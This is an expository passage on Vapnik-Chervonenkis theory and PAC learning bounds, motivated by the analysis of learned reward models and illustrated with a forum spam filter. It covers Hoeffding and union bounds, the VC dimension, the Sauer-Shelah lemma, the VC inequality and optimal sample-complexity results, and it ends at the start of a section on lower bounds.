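# VC theory and the formal analysis of learned reward functions and AI systems

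## What a score on a sample says about unseen cases

Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) theory is a branch of statistical learning theory that concerns rules a person or program has picked because they fit a set of examples. It gives conditions under which such a rule will also do well on new examples from the same source, and it quantifies how many examples this takes. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the central results in Moscow in the 1960s, and computer scientists made them part of the mathematical study of machine learning in the 1980s.

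One use of the theory is the analysis of learned reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to what an AI system does, with higher numbers for better behavior. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its outputs. A trained language model is a policy because it takes a prompt and produces a reply. For many tasks nobody can write the reward function down, because there is no formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second learned function that scores outputs, usually on human judgements about which of two replies is better. Then they train the policy to score well on it. The reward model scores far more replies than people ever judged, and its mistakes on those replies shape the policy, so a guarantee about its accuracy on them would be useful. Its agreement with people on the judged replies is evidence about the rest only under certain conditions.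 One condition is that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which may no longer hold once training changes what the policy produces.

### Messages, labels and two kinds of error

A filter that labels each message posted to an online forum as acceptable or not, for example, amounts to a reward function with only two values, 1 and 0. The theory models the forum as a probability distribution, which gives every possible message, together with its correct label, some chance of turning up next. Nobody knows this distribution, but the forum's owners have a sample of m messages that moderators have labelled. The theory treats these messages as independent draws from the distribution, meaning that no draw affects another.

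Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his version of the model, and all its results depend on it. In his example, a rain forecaster is tested on past days, and the assumption is reasonable for days far apart but doubtful for neighbouring ones. The same problem arises on the forum, where a spammer who posts one advert 500 times has supplied something much closer to one draw than to 500.

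The true error of a filter is the probability that it mislabels a new message from the distribution. Its sample error is the share of the messages at hand that it mislabels. Only the sample error is observable. In Langford's example, a forecaster that always predicts a dry day is wrong on 38 of 100 days, but its true error might well be 50%.

A learning method usually searches a hypothesis class, the set of functions from which it picks its answer, such as all filters that count words from a given list or all settings of the weights in a given neural network. Empirical risk minimisation picks the function in the class with the lowest sample error. In the realisable setting, some function in the class makes no errors at all. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such function, perhaps because moderators contradict one another or because no word list captures what they object to, so the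 method can only aim for the best function in the class.

### A filter chosen before the test

Suppose the owners settle on one filter first and only then collect fresh labelled messages. On each message the filter errs with a probability equal to its true error, so the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how far the average of such tosses can stray from its expected value. In the two-sided form, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives for sums of any bounded independent quantities, it becomes for error rates:

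Pr( |sample error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a nonnegative quantity reaches a level t by its mean divided by t. *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2024), a set of university course notes, applies this to e^(λ × gap), where the gap is the difference between the average and the expectation and λ is any positive number. The exponential turns a sum of independent terms into a product, and each factor has a known upper bound because a single error is either 0 or 1. Choosing the best λ then gives the exponent above. The 2 in front accounts for gaps in both directions.

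Call the right-hand side δ, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With 10,000 fresh messages and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A filter that mislabels 6% of the test messages therefore has a true error between roughly 4.6% and 7.4%. The 95% means that at most one in twenty samples of this size from the forum would give an error more than 1.4 points away from the true error. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages. The formula does not depend on how the filter works, so the same margin applies to a list of five rules and to a network with a trillion weights.

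When errors are rare, the formula gives a wider margin than necessary, because a coin that almost never lands heads gives less variable counts than a fair one. Langford recommends using the exact coin-toss probabilities instead. If the filter makes no mistakes on the 10,000 messages, the upper limit on its true error at 95% confidence is ln(1/δ)/m, or about 0.03 percentage points. The common practice of reporting the average plus or minus two standard errors would give an interval of zero width here, but no finite test can show that the true error is exactly zero.

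Langford describes the procedure as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples, because otherwise the calculation is not valid.

### When the same data have chosen the filter

Suppose a million filters each label messages by coin toss, with one toss made in advance for every possible message. The true error of each filter is practically 50%. On 10,000 labelled messages, a typical filter will have a sample error within a point of that, but the luckiest of the million will have a sample error of about 47.6%. That is 2.4 points below its true error, far outside the margin of 1.4 points. With only 20 labelled messages, the odds are better than even that at least one filter makes no mistakes.

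Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies because, as Sutherland explains, it needs the errors on different messages to be independent. When the whole sample is used to choose the filter, whether the chosen filter errs on the first message is not independent of whether it errs on the second. In her notes, she shows how bad the effect can get by fitting polynomials of rising degree to a few noisy points from a cubic curve. The mean squared error on the fitted points falls from 1.85 for a constant to 0.00 for degree 14. On fresh points, it is lowest for degree 3, at 0.34, and exceeds 778,000 for degree 14.

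For a finite class the repair is the union bound, the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. Let the bad event for a given filter be that its sample error misses its true error by more than ε. For one filter the chance of this is at most 2e^(−2mε²), so for a class H with |H| members the chance that any filter misses is at most |H| times as much. Solving for the margin as before gives

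ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

With a million candidates, the same 10,000 messages and the same 95% confidence, the margin rises from 1.4 to about 3.0 points. The wider margin allows for a candidate that scores well by luck. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a billion candidates would raise it only to 3.5. A developer who runs a hundred ready-made filters on one test set of this size and reports the best should likewise use a margin of 2.0 points.

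The union bound gives uniform convergence, which means that sample error is close to true error for every function in the class at once. This holds regardless of how the data are used to choose a function. For empirical risk minimisation, a second guarantee follows. The chosen filter's sample error is at most 3.0 points below its true error, the best filter's sample error is at most 3.0 points above its true error, and the chosen filter's sample error is no higher than the best filter's. The chosen filter's true error is therefore at most about 5.9 points above the lowest in the class (the two margins add up to 5.9 before rounding). Both guarantees require the class to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Someone who thinks up a new candidate after studying the sample has to count every candidate that other samples would have suggested.

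### Probably approximately correct learning

A learning method is probably approximately correct (PAC) for a hypothesis class if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size large enough that the method returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function whose true error is at most ε. The same sample size must work for every distribution. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. This is the realisable version, which assumes that some function in the class has zero true error. In the agnostic version, the true error may exceed that of the best function in the class by at most ε.

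The agnostic setting requires many more messages than the realisable one. Suppose there are a million candidates, ε is 5 percentage points and the confidence level is 95% (δ = 0.05). In the realisable setting, a filter with a true error above ε gets through m messages without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and a union bound over the class then gives a sample size of ln(|H|/δ)/ε, or about 340 messages. Sutherland's agnostic bound for finite classes, (2/ε²) ln((|H|+1)/δ), gives about 13,450. When a perfect filter exists, a single mistake rules out a candidate. Otherwise the method has to distinguish a filter that is wrong 10% of the time from one that is wrong 15% of the time, which takes many more messages.

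In this definition, "whatever the distribution" means that the sample size has to work for any forum, however odd its traffic, but the new messages must still come from the same forum as the labelled ones. *VC Theory Overview*, an introductory essay, points out that a kind of message that was improbable in the sample's source must therefore also be improbable in use. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a given class contains a good filter. If the best word-list filter is wrong on 30% of messages, an agnostic PAC method will find one that is wrong on 30% or slightly more.

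### Two lines of work

Two groups studied these questions independently. Learning machines were a popular subject at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow in the 1960s, according to Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968. In its introduction, they already said that they wanted a uniform law of large numbers in order to build learning algorithms. The full proofs followed in Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. The paper treats the purely statistical problem of estimating the probabilities of a whole class of events from one sample, and does not consider computing time.

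*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) is mainly about computing time. Valiant called a class of programs learnable if some procedure finds a good approximation to any member of it, with high probability, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy wanted. His definition was stricter than the later one in one respect, since the learned program could wrongly reject cases but never wrongly accept them. He proved that three families of logical formulas are learnable and gave an argument from cryptography that many others are not. If a cipher is secure even against an opponent who can see the encryption of messages he chooses, then the encrypting function is easy to compute, but no feasible procedure can learn it from examples. There may therefore be enough data for a PAC guarantee but no practical way to use them.

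In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues extended Valiant's model from logical formulas to regions of space and used the methods of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to determine which classes of regions are learnable. Such classes nearly always contain infinitely many regions.

### Infinite classes

The union bound gives no guarantee for an infinite class. Suppose the forum's filter computes a score for each message and rejects every message that scores above a threshold. The threshold can be any real number, so |H| is infinite, which makes its logarithm and the margin infinite too.

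Every class is finite in practice, because a computer stores each number in finitely many bits, but the finite-class bound can still require a huge number of examples. Sutherland calculates it for an image network that takes up 100 megabytes, which is small by present standards. The class has up to 2^800,000,000 members, and the bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with only 50% confidence, an error within 20 percentage points of the best in the class. She attributes this excess to the union bound, which treats each function as a separate risk. Two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight make almost exactly the same mistakes, yet the bound adds up their chances of failure as if they had nothing in common.

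For some infinite classes, there is a direct proof that a finite sample is enough. Blumer and colleagues take the concept of a man of "medium build", defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner sees randomly chosen men, each labelled as medium build or not, and guesses the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This guess always lies inside the true rectangle, so its errors all fall in the border between the two. Suppose we mark off a strip along each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If every strip contains at least one example, the guess reaches into all four and its error is below ε. The chance that m draws all miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, which is less than e^(−mε/4), so the chance that they miss any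 of the four is less than 4e^(−mε/4). A sample of (4/ε) ln(4/δ) men therefore keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 5% error at 95% confidence, that is 351 men, even though there are infinitely many rectangles and the learner knows nothing about how weight and height are distributed.

The argument relies on the rectangle's four sides. Blumer and colleagues note that it is unclear how to extend it even to circles, half-planes or tilted rectangles, let alone to a filter with thousands of adjustable weights. A general method has to measure the size of a class of functions by something other than how many functions it contains. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the different ways the functions can label a finite sample, and the VC dimension developed from that count.

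## Measuring how many patterns a class of functions can fit

A filter that rejects every message scoring above a threshold can use infinitely many thresholds, but most of them are indistinguishable from one another on a given set of 10,000 messages. When the messages are sorted by score, moving the threshold within the gap between two neighbouring scores changes no decision. There are at most 10,001 gaps, counting the two ends, so these filters can label the messages in at most 10,001 ways. There are 2^10,000 conceivable labellings, a number with 3,011 digits.

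Any class of yes/no functions, even an infinite one, produces finitely many labellings of m points, because there are only 2^m ways to label each point 1 or 0. Two functions that produce the same labelling have the same sample error, so we can count labellings instead of functions. The upper limit of 2^m is too high to be useful by itself. Sutherland calculates that it only limits the expected gap between true and sample error to about 1.2, and the gap can never exceed 1 anyway. But many classes, like the thresholds, produce far fewer than 2^m labellings.

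### The growth function

Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined the growth function Γ(m) of a class as the largest number of different labellings the class can produce on any set of m points. For thresholds on a line, Γ(m) = m + 1. At the other extreme, they gave the class of all open sets on a line segment. An open set can consist of a tiny interval around each point in any chosen subset, so this class produces every labelling and Γ(m) = 2^m.

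The maximum is needed because some samples allow fewer labellings than others. For example, if two messages have the same score, no threshold separates them. Taking the maximum also removes the probability distribution from the calculation, which suits the PAC definition. But the count may be much too high for a forum whose messages never resemble the sample that allows the most labellings.

The growth function can't replace |H| directly in the union bound, because the sample determines which labellings are counted. The proof of the generalisation bound needs a further step to handle this dependence.

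### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of the class, written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. Equivalently, d is the largest m for which the growth function Γ(m) equals 2^m.

When a class shatters the points in a sample, some function in it fits the labels perfectly whatever they are, even if they were assigned by coin toss. So a perfect fit is not evidence that the function captures a real pattern.

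Proving that a class has dimension d takes two steps. The first is to find one set of d points that the class shatters. The second is to show that it shatters no set of d + 1 points, which also rules out larger sets because a class that shatters a set also shatters every subset of it.

**Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1.** A threshold above a message's score accepts the message and a threshold below it rejects the message, so the class shatters any single message. For two messages with different scores, no threshold rejects the lower-scoring one and accepts the higher-scoring one. One of the four labellings is therefore missing, so the class cannot shatter the pair.

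**Intervals on a line** have VC dimension 2. An interval filter might accept messages between 20 and 2,000 characters long. Given two messages of different lengths, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. With three messages, no interval contains the shortest and the longest but leaves out the one in between. On m messages of different lengths, an interval can pick out any group that is consecutive in length, or no messages, so Γ(m) = 1 + m(m + 1)/2.

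**Half-planes have dimension 3.** Suppose each message is a point on a chart of links against capital letters, and the filter accepts everything on one side of a straight line. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate any one of them from the other two, or leave all three on the same side. Either side can be the accepted one, so this covers all eight labellings. Three points in a row don't work, because no line separates the middle one from both its neighbours, but the definition requires only one set of three that does.

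Four points can be arranged in two ways. In the first, one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three (a flattened triangle if the points are in a row). A half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle, so it can't leave out the fourth point. In the second, the points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. No half-plane contains both ends of one diagonal and neither end of the other, because the crossing point would have to lie both inside and outside the half-plane.

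The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. In n-dimensional space, a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the class of half-spaces has VC dimension n + 1. It shatters the set made up of the origin and the n points one unit along each axis. It can't shatter n + 2 points because, by Radon's theorem, any n + 2 points can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. (A group's convex hull is the smallest set that contains the group and the whole straight segment between any two of the set's own points.) For example, suppose a filter gives a weight to each of 10,000 listed words and accepts a message when the weighted count passes a cut-off. Each such filter is a half-space in 10,000 dimensions, so the class of these filters has VC dimension 10,001 and can fit any labels on a blank message and 10,000 one-word messages, one for each listed word.

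Upright rectangles, the class in the "medium build" example, have VC dimension 4. They shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they cannot shatter any set of five, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains every remaining point.

A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, because producing all 2^d labellings of d points requires at least 2^d different functions. A class of a million filters therefore has dimension at most 19. The dimension may be much lower, as with a million different thresholds on a line, which have dimension 1.

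*VC Theory Overview* gives the convex sets in the plane as an example of a class with infinite VC dimension. For any number of points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are a chosen subset is convex and leaves out the other points, so the class shatters the whole set.

### One parameter and infinite dimension

These examples suggest that the VC dimension of a class equals its number of adjustable parameters. A threshold has one parameter, an interval two and an upright rectangle four. The usual formula for a half-plane, w₁x + w₂y + b ≥ 0, has three, although two would be enough because multiplying all three by the same positive number gives the same half-plane. Sutherland gives circles a VC dimension of 3, and a circle has two parameters for its centre and one for its radius.

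A class of functions can have infinite VC dimension even if it has only one adjustable number. One example is the class of thresholded sine waves, in which a filter with adjustable frequency ω labels a number x with 1 if sin(ωx) is positive and with 0 otherwise.

We can see this with the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, up to any number m of them. For any labelling, we get ω by starting with 1, adding a power of ten for each point that should get the label 0, and multiplying the total by π. The power is 10 for the point 0.1, 100 for 0.01 and 1,000 for 0.001. For the labels 0, 1, 0 this gives ω = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1,011π, and the three values of ωx are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. When a multiple of π is not a whole number, its sine is positive if the whole-number part is even and negative if it is odd. Here the whole-number parts are 101, 10 and 1, so the sines are negative, positive and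 negative, which gives the labels 0, 1, 0.

The method works for every labelling. Multiplying by x shifts the decimal point so that the digit for x lands in the units place. The digits to its left contribute only even numbers, and the digits to its right contribute a fraction too small to matter. In effect, ω lists the labels as digits, and a single real number can encode a list of any length.

This class does not shatter every set. For example, it cannot give the evenly spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0, 1. An infinite dimension only requires that, for every size, some set of that size can be shattered. The dimension is infinite only if ω has unlimited precision. If a computer stores ω in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 filters, and their dimension is at most 64.

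A class can also have many parameters and a small VC dimension. If a threshold is the sum of a thousand adjustable numbers, the filters are the same as before, so their VC dimension is still 1. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine a class's capacity, meaning how many patterns it can fit. *VC Theory Overview* lists the architecture, activation function, and parameter count as influences on a neural network's VC dimension.

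### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

The VC dimension is defined by the point at which a class stops producing all labellings. By itself this says little about what happens afterwards. A class of dimension 3 misses at least one of the 16 labellings of any four points, but it might conceivably go on to produce almost all the labellings of ten points or a thousand. The Sauer-Shelah lemma rules this out. If a class has VC dimension d, then

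Γ(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of m. The right-hand side is the number of subsets of the m points that have at most d members.

For d = 3 and m = 10, the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176. Ten points have 1,024 possible labellings, so a class of VC dimension 3 leaves out at least 848 of them.

Sutherland proves the lemma from a stronger result by Alain Pajor, that a class produces at most as many labellings of a finite sample as it shatters subsets of that sample. The lemma follows because a class of dimension d shatters no subset with more than d members, and the sum above counts all subsets with at most d members.

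Pajor's statement has a short proof by induction on the number of labellings. If the class produces only one labelling, the statement holds because every class shatters the empty set, which has just one labelling. If the class produces more than one, some functions label some point x as 1 and others label it as 0, which splits the class into two parts. Each part produces fewer labellings than the whole class, so the statement holds for it by the induction hypothesis. The parts have no labelling in common, since they disagree about x, so the number of labellings the whole class produces is the sum of the numbers for the two parts.

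The last step is to show that the number of subsets the whole class shatters is at least the sum of the numbers shattered by each half. Neither half shatters a subset containing x, because all the functions in a half give x the same label. If only one half shatters a subset T, the whole class also shatters T, so T adds one to both the whole class's total and the halves' combined total. If both halves shatter T, it adds two to the halves' combined total. But the whole class then shatters both T and the set formed by adding x to T, because it can produce every labelling of T with either label for x. Neither half shatters this larger set, so it makes up for the double count.

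For example, thresholds on three points produce four labellings and shatter four subsets: the empty set and the three single-point sets.

### From exponential to polynomial growth

The growth function doubles with every new point up to m = d. After that, it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d. The numbers for a class of dimension 3 are as follows.

| Points (m) | Conceivable labellings | Most that a class of dimension 3 can produce |
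|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 |

The proof that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971 shows why the doubling stops. Suppose a class of dimension 3 labels nine points, and we add a tenth. Some labellings of the nine allow only one label for the new point, and others allow both. Each labelling that allows both adds one to the total. If the labellings that allow both included all eight patterns on some three of the old points, the class would shatter those three points together with the new one, but a class of dimension 3 can't shatter four points. So the number of labellings that allow both is at most 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, the limit for a class of dimension 2 on nine points. A class of dimension 3 has at most 130 labellings of nine points, so it has at most 130 + 46 = 176 labellings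 of ten.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis noticed that the same recurrence gives the largest number of pieces that flat boundaries can divide a space into. For example, ten straight cuts through a cake make at most 176 pieces.

Their theorem says that the growth function either equals 2^m for every m or stays below m^k + 1 for some fixed k. No class has a growth function in between, such as 2^√m. This matters because the union bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. On 10,000 messages, a class of dimension 3 produces at most about 1.7 × 10¹¹ labellings, whose base-2 logarithm is about 37, compared with 10,000 for a class that shatters the messages.

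Later calculations often use a simpler upper limit, which Sutherland derives from the lemma for m ≥ d:

Γ(m) ≤ (em/d)^d

Here e is about 2.718. The logarithm of the right-hand side is d ln(em/d), so for fixed d it grows in proportion to ln m. The simplification loses some accuracy on small samples. For example, it gives about 744 instead of 176 when d = 3 and m = 10.

The sum in the lemma can't be improved for classes in general. *What is the minimal cardinal of a family* (2015) gives the standard example, the family of all subsets with at most d members. For d = 3, this corresponds to filters that accept at most three messages. They shatter any three messages but can't shatter four, because they can't accept all four. On ten messages they produce exactly 176 labellings, which equals the sum. Half-planes also have dimension 3, but they produce at most m² − m + 2 labellings on m points, which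 is 92 for ten points.

### Several discoverers

Vapnik and Chervonenkis first announced the result as Theorem 1 of their 1968 note. They gave no proof there, probably for lack of space, Bottou thinks. The full paper reached its journal in May 1969. Norbert Sauer published his proof in 1972. The only reason he gave for writing the paper was that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had asked him whether the statement was true. Sauer later recalled finding the proof within a few weeks of Erdős raising the question on a visit to Calgary.

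Shelah (1972), in *A Combinatorial Problem*, approached the subject from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. According to *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, a note on Bottou's website, two mathematicians looked for the lemma in Shelah's paper without success before the probabilist Richard Dudley found it in Definition 1.5. *On the density of sets of vectors* (1983) credits the lemma to Sauer and, independently, to Micha Perles and Saharon Shelah. Sauer passed on a second-hand story that Perles proved the lemma at Shelah's request, that both men forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked Perles to prove it again.

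These discoveries may not have been entirely independent. Dudley had reviewed the 1968 note for *Mathematical Reviews*, and Bottou suspects that the note and the review caught the attention of eminent mathematicians and so reached their collaborators, though he says this can't be established with certainty. Sauer did not remember where Erdős had got the question.

The published bounds also differ slightly. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the smallest sample size at which a class cannot produce every labelling, which is d + 1, and their sum has one more term than Sauer's. For d = 3 and m = 10, their theorem gives fewer than 386 labellings, while Sauer's gives at most 176, which is the best possible bound. *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* says the difference has minimal impact on learning theory, since the extra term raises the polynomial's degree by only one.

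## From the VC dimension to a generalisation bound

The growth function limits the number of ways a class can label the sample, but a generalisation bound also involves each filter's true error, which depends on every message the forum might receive. Two filters can label all 10,000 messages in the sample identically and still have very different true errors.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by replacing the true error with the error on a second, imaginary sample. The two samples together contain 2m messages, which the class can label in at most Γ(2m) ways. The result, which textbooks call the VC inequality, holds for every distribution:

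Pr( |sample error − true error| > ε for some function in the class ) ≤ 4 Γ(2m) e^(−mε²/8)

It has the same form as the bound for a finite class, 2|H|e^(−2mε²), with Γ(2m) in place of |H| and worse constants.

### A second sample

The proof uses a hypothetical second batch of m labelled messages, drawn independently from the same distribution. The forum's owners don't have to collect it. *Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2024) mentions the name "ghost sample" for this batch.

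Suppose the real sample is misleading, meaning that at least one filter in the class has a sample error more than ε away from its true error. We pick one such filter using only the real sample, so the second batch is independent of that choice and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−mε²/2), the filter's error on the second batch is within ε/2 of its true error, in which case its errors on the two batches differ by more than ε/2.

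That probability is at least one half if e^(−mε²/2) ≤ 1/4, which for 10,000 messages means any ε above 1.7 percentage points. So when the real sample is misleading, there is at least an even chance that the two batches disagree noticeably about some filter. It follows that

Pr( some filter's sample error is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2 × Pr( some filter's errors on the two batches differ by more than ε/2 )

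*Proof of the VC Inequality* (Lin and Abu-Mostafa, 2008) gives this argument. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used Chebyshev's inequality, a cruder bound based on the variance, and needed m to be at least 2/ε². Neither condition restricts the final result, because the right-hand side of the VC inequality exceeds 1 whenever either fails.

### Random swaps and the union bound

The right-hand side now involves only 2m messages. They are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping messages between the two batches gives an equally likely pair of batches. We can therefore first draw a pool of 2m messages and then split it randomly into halves.

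With the pool fixed, only its division into halves is random. Two filters that label the pool in the same way make the same mistakes on it, so they have the same error on each half of any division. The class produces at most Γ(2m) different labellings of the pool, so the union bound can be taken over these labellings.

The remaining step is to bound the chance that one filter's error rates on the two halves differ by more than ε/2. Suppose a filter mislabels 600 messages in a pool of 20,000, or 3%. If 400 of the mistakes fall in the first half and 200 in the second, the error rates on the halves are 4% and 2%. They differ by two points, and each is one point from the pool's 3%. In general, the difference between the halves is twice the distance of either half from the pool average, so a difference above ε/2 requires the first half to be more than ε/4 from the average. The first half is a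 random draw of m messages without replacement. The lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* point out that Hoeffding's inequality also holds for such draws. The chance of a difference above ε/2 is therefore at most 2e^(−2m(ε/4)²), which equals 2e^(−mε²/8).

Multiplying by Γ(2m) for the union bound and by 2 for the second-sample step gives the VC inequality. The bound holds for every pool, so it also holds on average over random pools.

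The proof halves ε twice, once to compare two samples and once to compare one of them with the two combined. Each halving divides the exponent by four, so Hoeffding's 2mε² becomes mε²/8.

### The margin for half-spaces in ten dimensions

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and inserting the Sauer-Shelah limit, Γ(2m) ≤ (2em/d)^d, gives the margin

ε = √( (8/m) × ( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) )

Suppose a filter measures ten features of each message, such as its length and its number of links, and accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such filters are half-spaces in 10 dimensions, which have VC dimension d = 11. With m = 10,000 messages and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), d ln(2em/d) is 93.6 and ln(4/δ) is 4.4. Their sum times 8/m is 0.078, and the square root is 0.28. A filter that mislabels 6% of the sample might therefore mislabel up to 34% of new messages.

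| Labelled messages | Margin at 95% confidence, d = 11 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 |

The margin exceeds 1 with fewer than about 525 messages, so the bound is vacuous. For comparison, a single filter chosen in advance had a margin of 0.014 with 10,000 messages.

Almost all of the margin comes from the size of the class. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% widens it only from 0.280 to 0.295. Using the exact sum in the Sauer-Shelah lemma instead of the simplified form would reduce the 0.280 only to 0.277. The two halvings of ε have a much larger effect, since without them the same count of labellings would give a margin of about 0.07.

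For empirical risk minimisation, the margin doubles, as in the finite case. With 100,000 messages, the chosen half-space's true error is at most 20 percentage points above that of the best half-space.

### How many examples are enough

As with finite classes, far fewer examples suffice if some function in the class is perfect, because the exponent in the bound then contains ε instead of ε². Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, use an explicit version for whole classes, which they derive from the work of Blumer and colleagues. The probability that any function in the class has a true error above ε and still fits all m examples is at most

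2 (13/ε)^(2d) e^(−εm/4)

For the ten-feature filter, with ε and δ both at 5%, about 10,100 messages are enough. If no half-space classifies every message correctly, the VC inequality requires about 2 million messages to guarantee that empirical risk minimisation comes within 5 percentage points of the best half-space.

Ignoring constant factors, the sample sizes are as follows.

| Setting | Empirical risk minimisation | Best possible method |
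|---|---|---|
| Realisable | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε |
| Agnostic | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |

The early agnostic bounds also had a factor of ln(1/ε) next to d. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) mainly credits Michel Talagrand's 1994 work with removing this factor. He used chaining, a technique that groups functions by similarity at finer and finer scales, so that functions that nearly agree no longer count as entirely separate risks. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) obtains the same rate for classes whose functions may be undefined on some inputs.

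In the realisable setting, the logarithm can't be removed for empirical risk minimisation in general, because several functions may fit the sample perfectly and some rules for choosing among them do worse than the optimal rate. Hans Simon reduced the factor to a very slowly growing function by having several classifiers vote. Steve Hanneke then removed it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) by taking a majority vote of classifiers trained on carefully selected parts of the data.

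Researchers later looked for simpler methods. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) studied a vote among three classifiers, each making no mistakes on the separate third of the sample it was trained on. They proved that the vote's expected error is of the optimal order, which a single empirical risk minimiser can't achieve, and conjectured that the same holds with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture. The vote misclassifies a message only if at least two of the classifiers do. Since the thirds are independent, the overlap between two classifiers' mistakes is small enough to remove the logarithm.

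The proof gives an error of at most 10⁷ × (d + ln(1/δ))/m. For the ten-feature filter to reach 5% error at 95% confidence, this formula requires 2.8 billion messages, while the older bound, which includes a logarithm, requires 10,100. "Optimal" describes how the sample size grows, and the theorem does not help in choosing an actual sample size.

Real problems often lie between the two settings, with a best function that is good but imperfect. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a method whose excess over the best error L* is, up to a constant factor, at most

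√( L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m

Only the 1/m term remains when L* is zero, and the square root dominates when L* is large. If the best filter errs on 1% of messages and we want to come within one percentage point of it, both terms require samples of the same order, so the problem is about as easy as the realisable one. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi proved a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constant in Mathiasen and colleagues' guarantee is in the hundreds of millions.

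### The one-inclusion graph

Decades before these results, David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a method with an optimal expected error in the realisable setting and a very small constant. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) states that, given m − 1 labelled examples, the method predicts the label of one new case with an error probability of at most d/m. For the ten-feature filter and 9,999 labelled messages, this bound is 0.11%.

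The one-inclusion graph has a dot for every labelling that the class can produce on m messages, made up of the labelled messages and the new one. A line joins two dots if their labellings differ on exactly one message. At most two dots agree with the known labels. If there is only one, the method predicts its label for the new message. If there are two, they differ only on the new message, so a line joins them. The method has already placed an arrow on that line, without using the labels, and it predicts the label of the dot at the arrow's head.

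We must choose the arrows so that mistakes are rare whatever the true labelling is. For example, with three messages sorted by score and filters that accept everything below a threshold, the possible labellings are 111, 110, 100 and 000, which form a chain. We point every arrow towards 111. If the truth is 100 and we hide the second label, both 110 and 100 remain possible, and the arrow points to 110, which is wrong. Hiding the first or third label leads to a correct prediction, so we make one mistake in three rounds.

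In general, the method errs on a hidden message exactly when the arrow on that line points away from the true labelling. If we hide each of the m messages in turn, the number of mistakes is therefore the number of arrows leaving the true labelling. Haussler and his coauthors proved that any n dots in the graph have at most dn lines between them. By Hall's theorem, a standard result on matching, we can choose the arrows' directions so that at most d leave each dot. The new message is equally likely to be any of the m, so the method errs on it with probability at most d/m.

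This guarantee holds on average over samples. For a single sample, Markov's inequality gives a weaker guarantee, that the error is at most 2.2% with 95% probability. The method's answers, taken together, may also match no function in the class.

### A lower bound from random labels

All these sample sizes grow in proportion to d. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) uses the following coin-toss argument to show that this is unavoidable.

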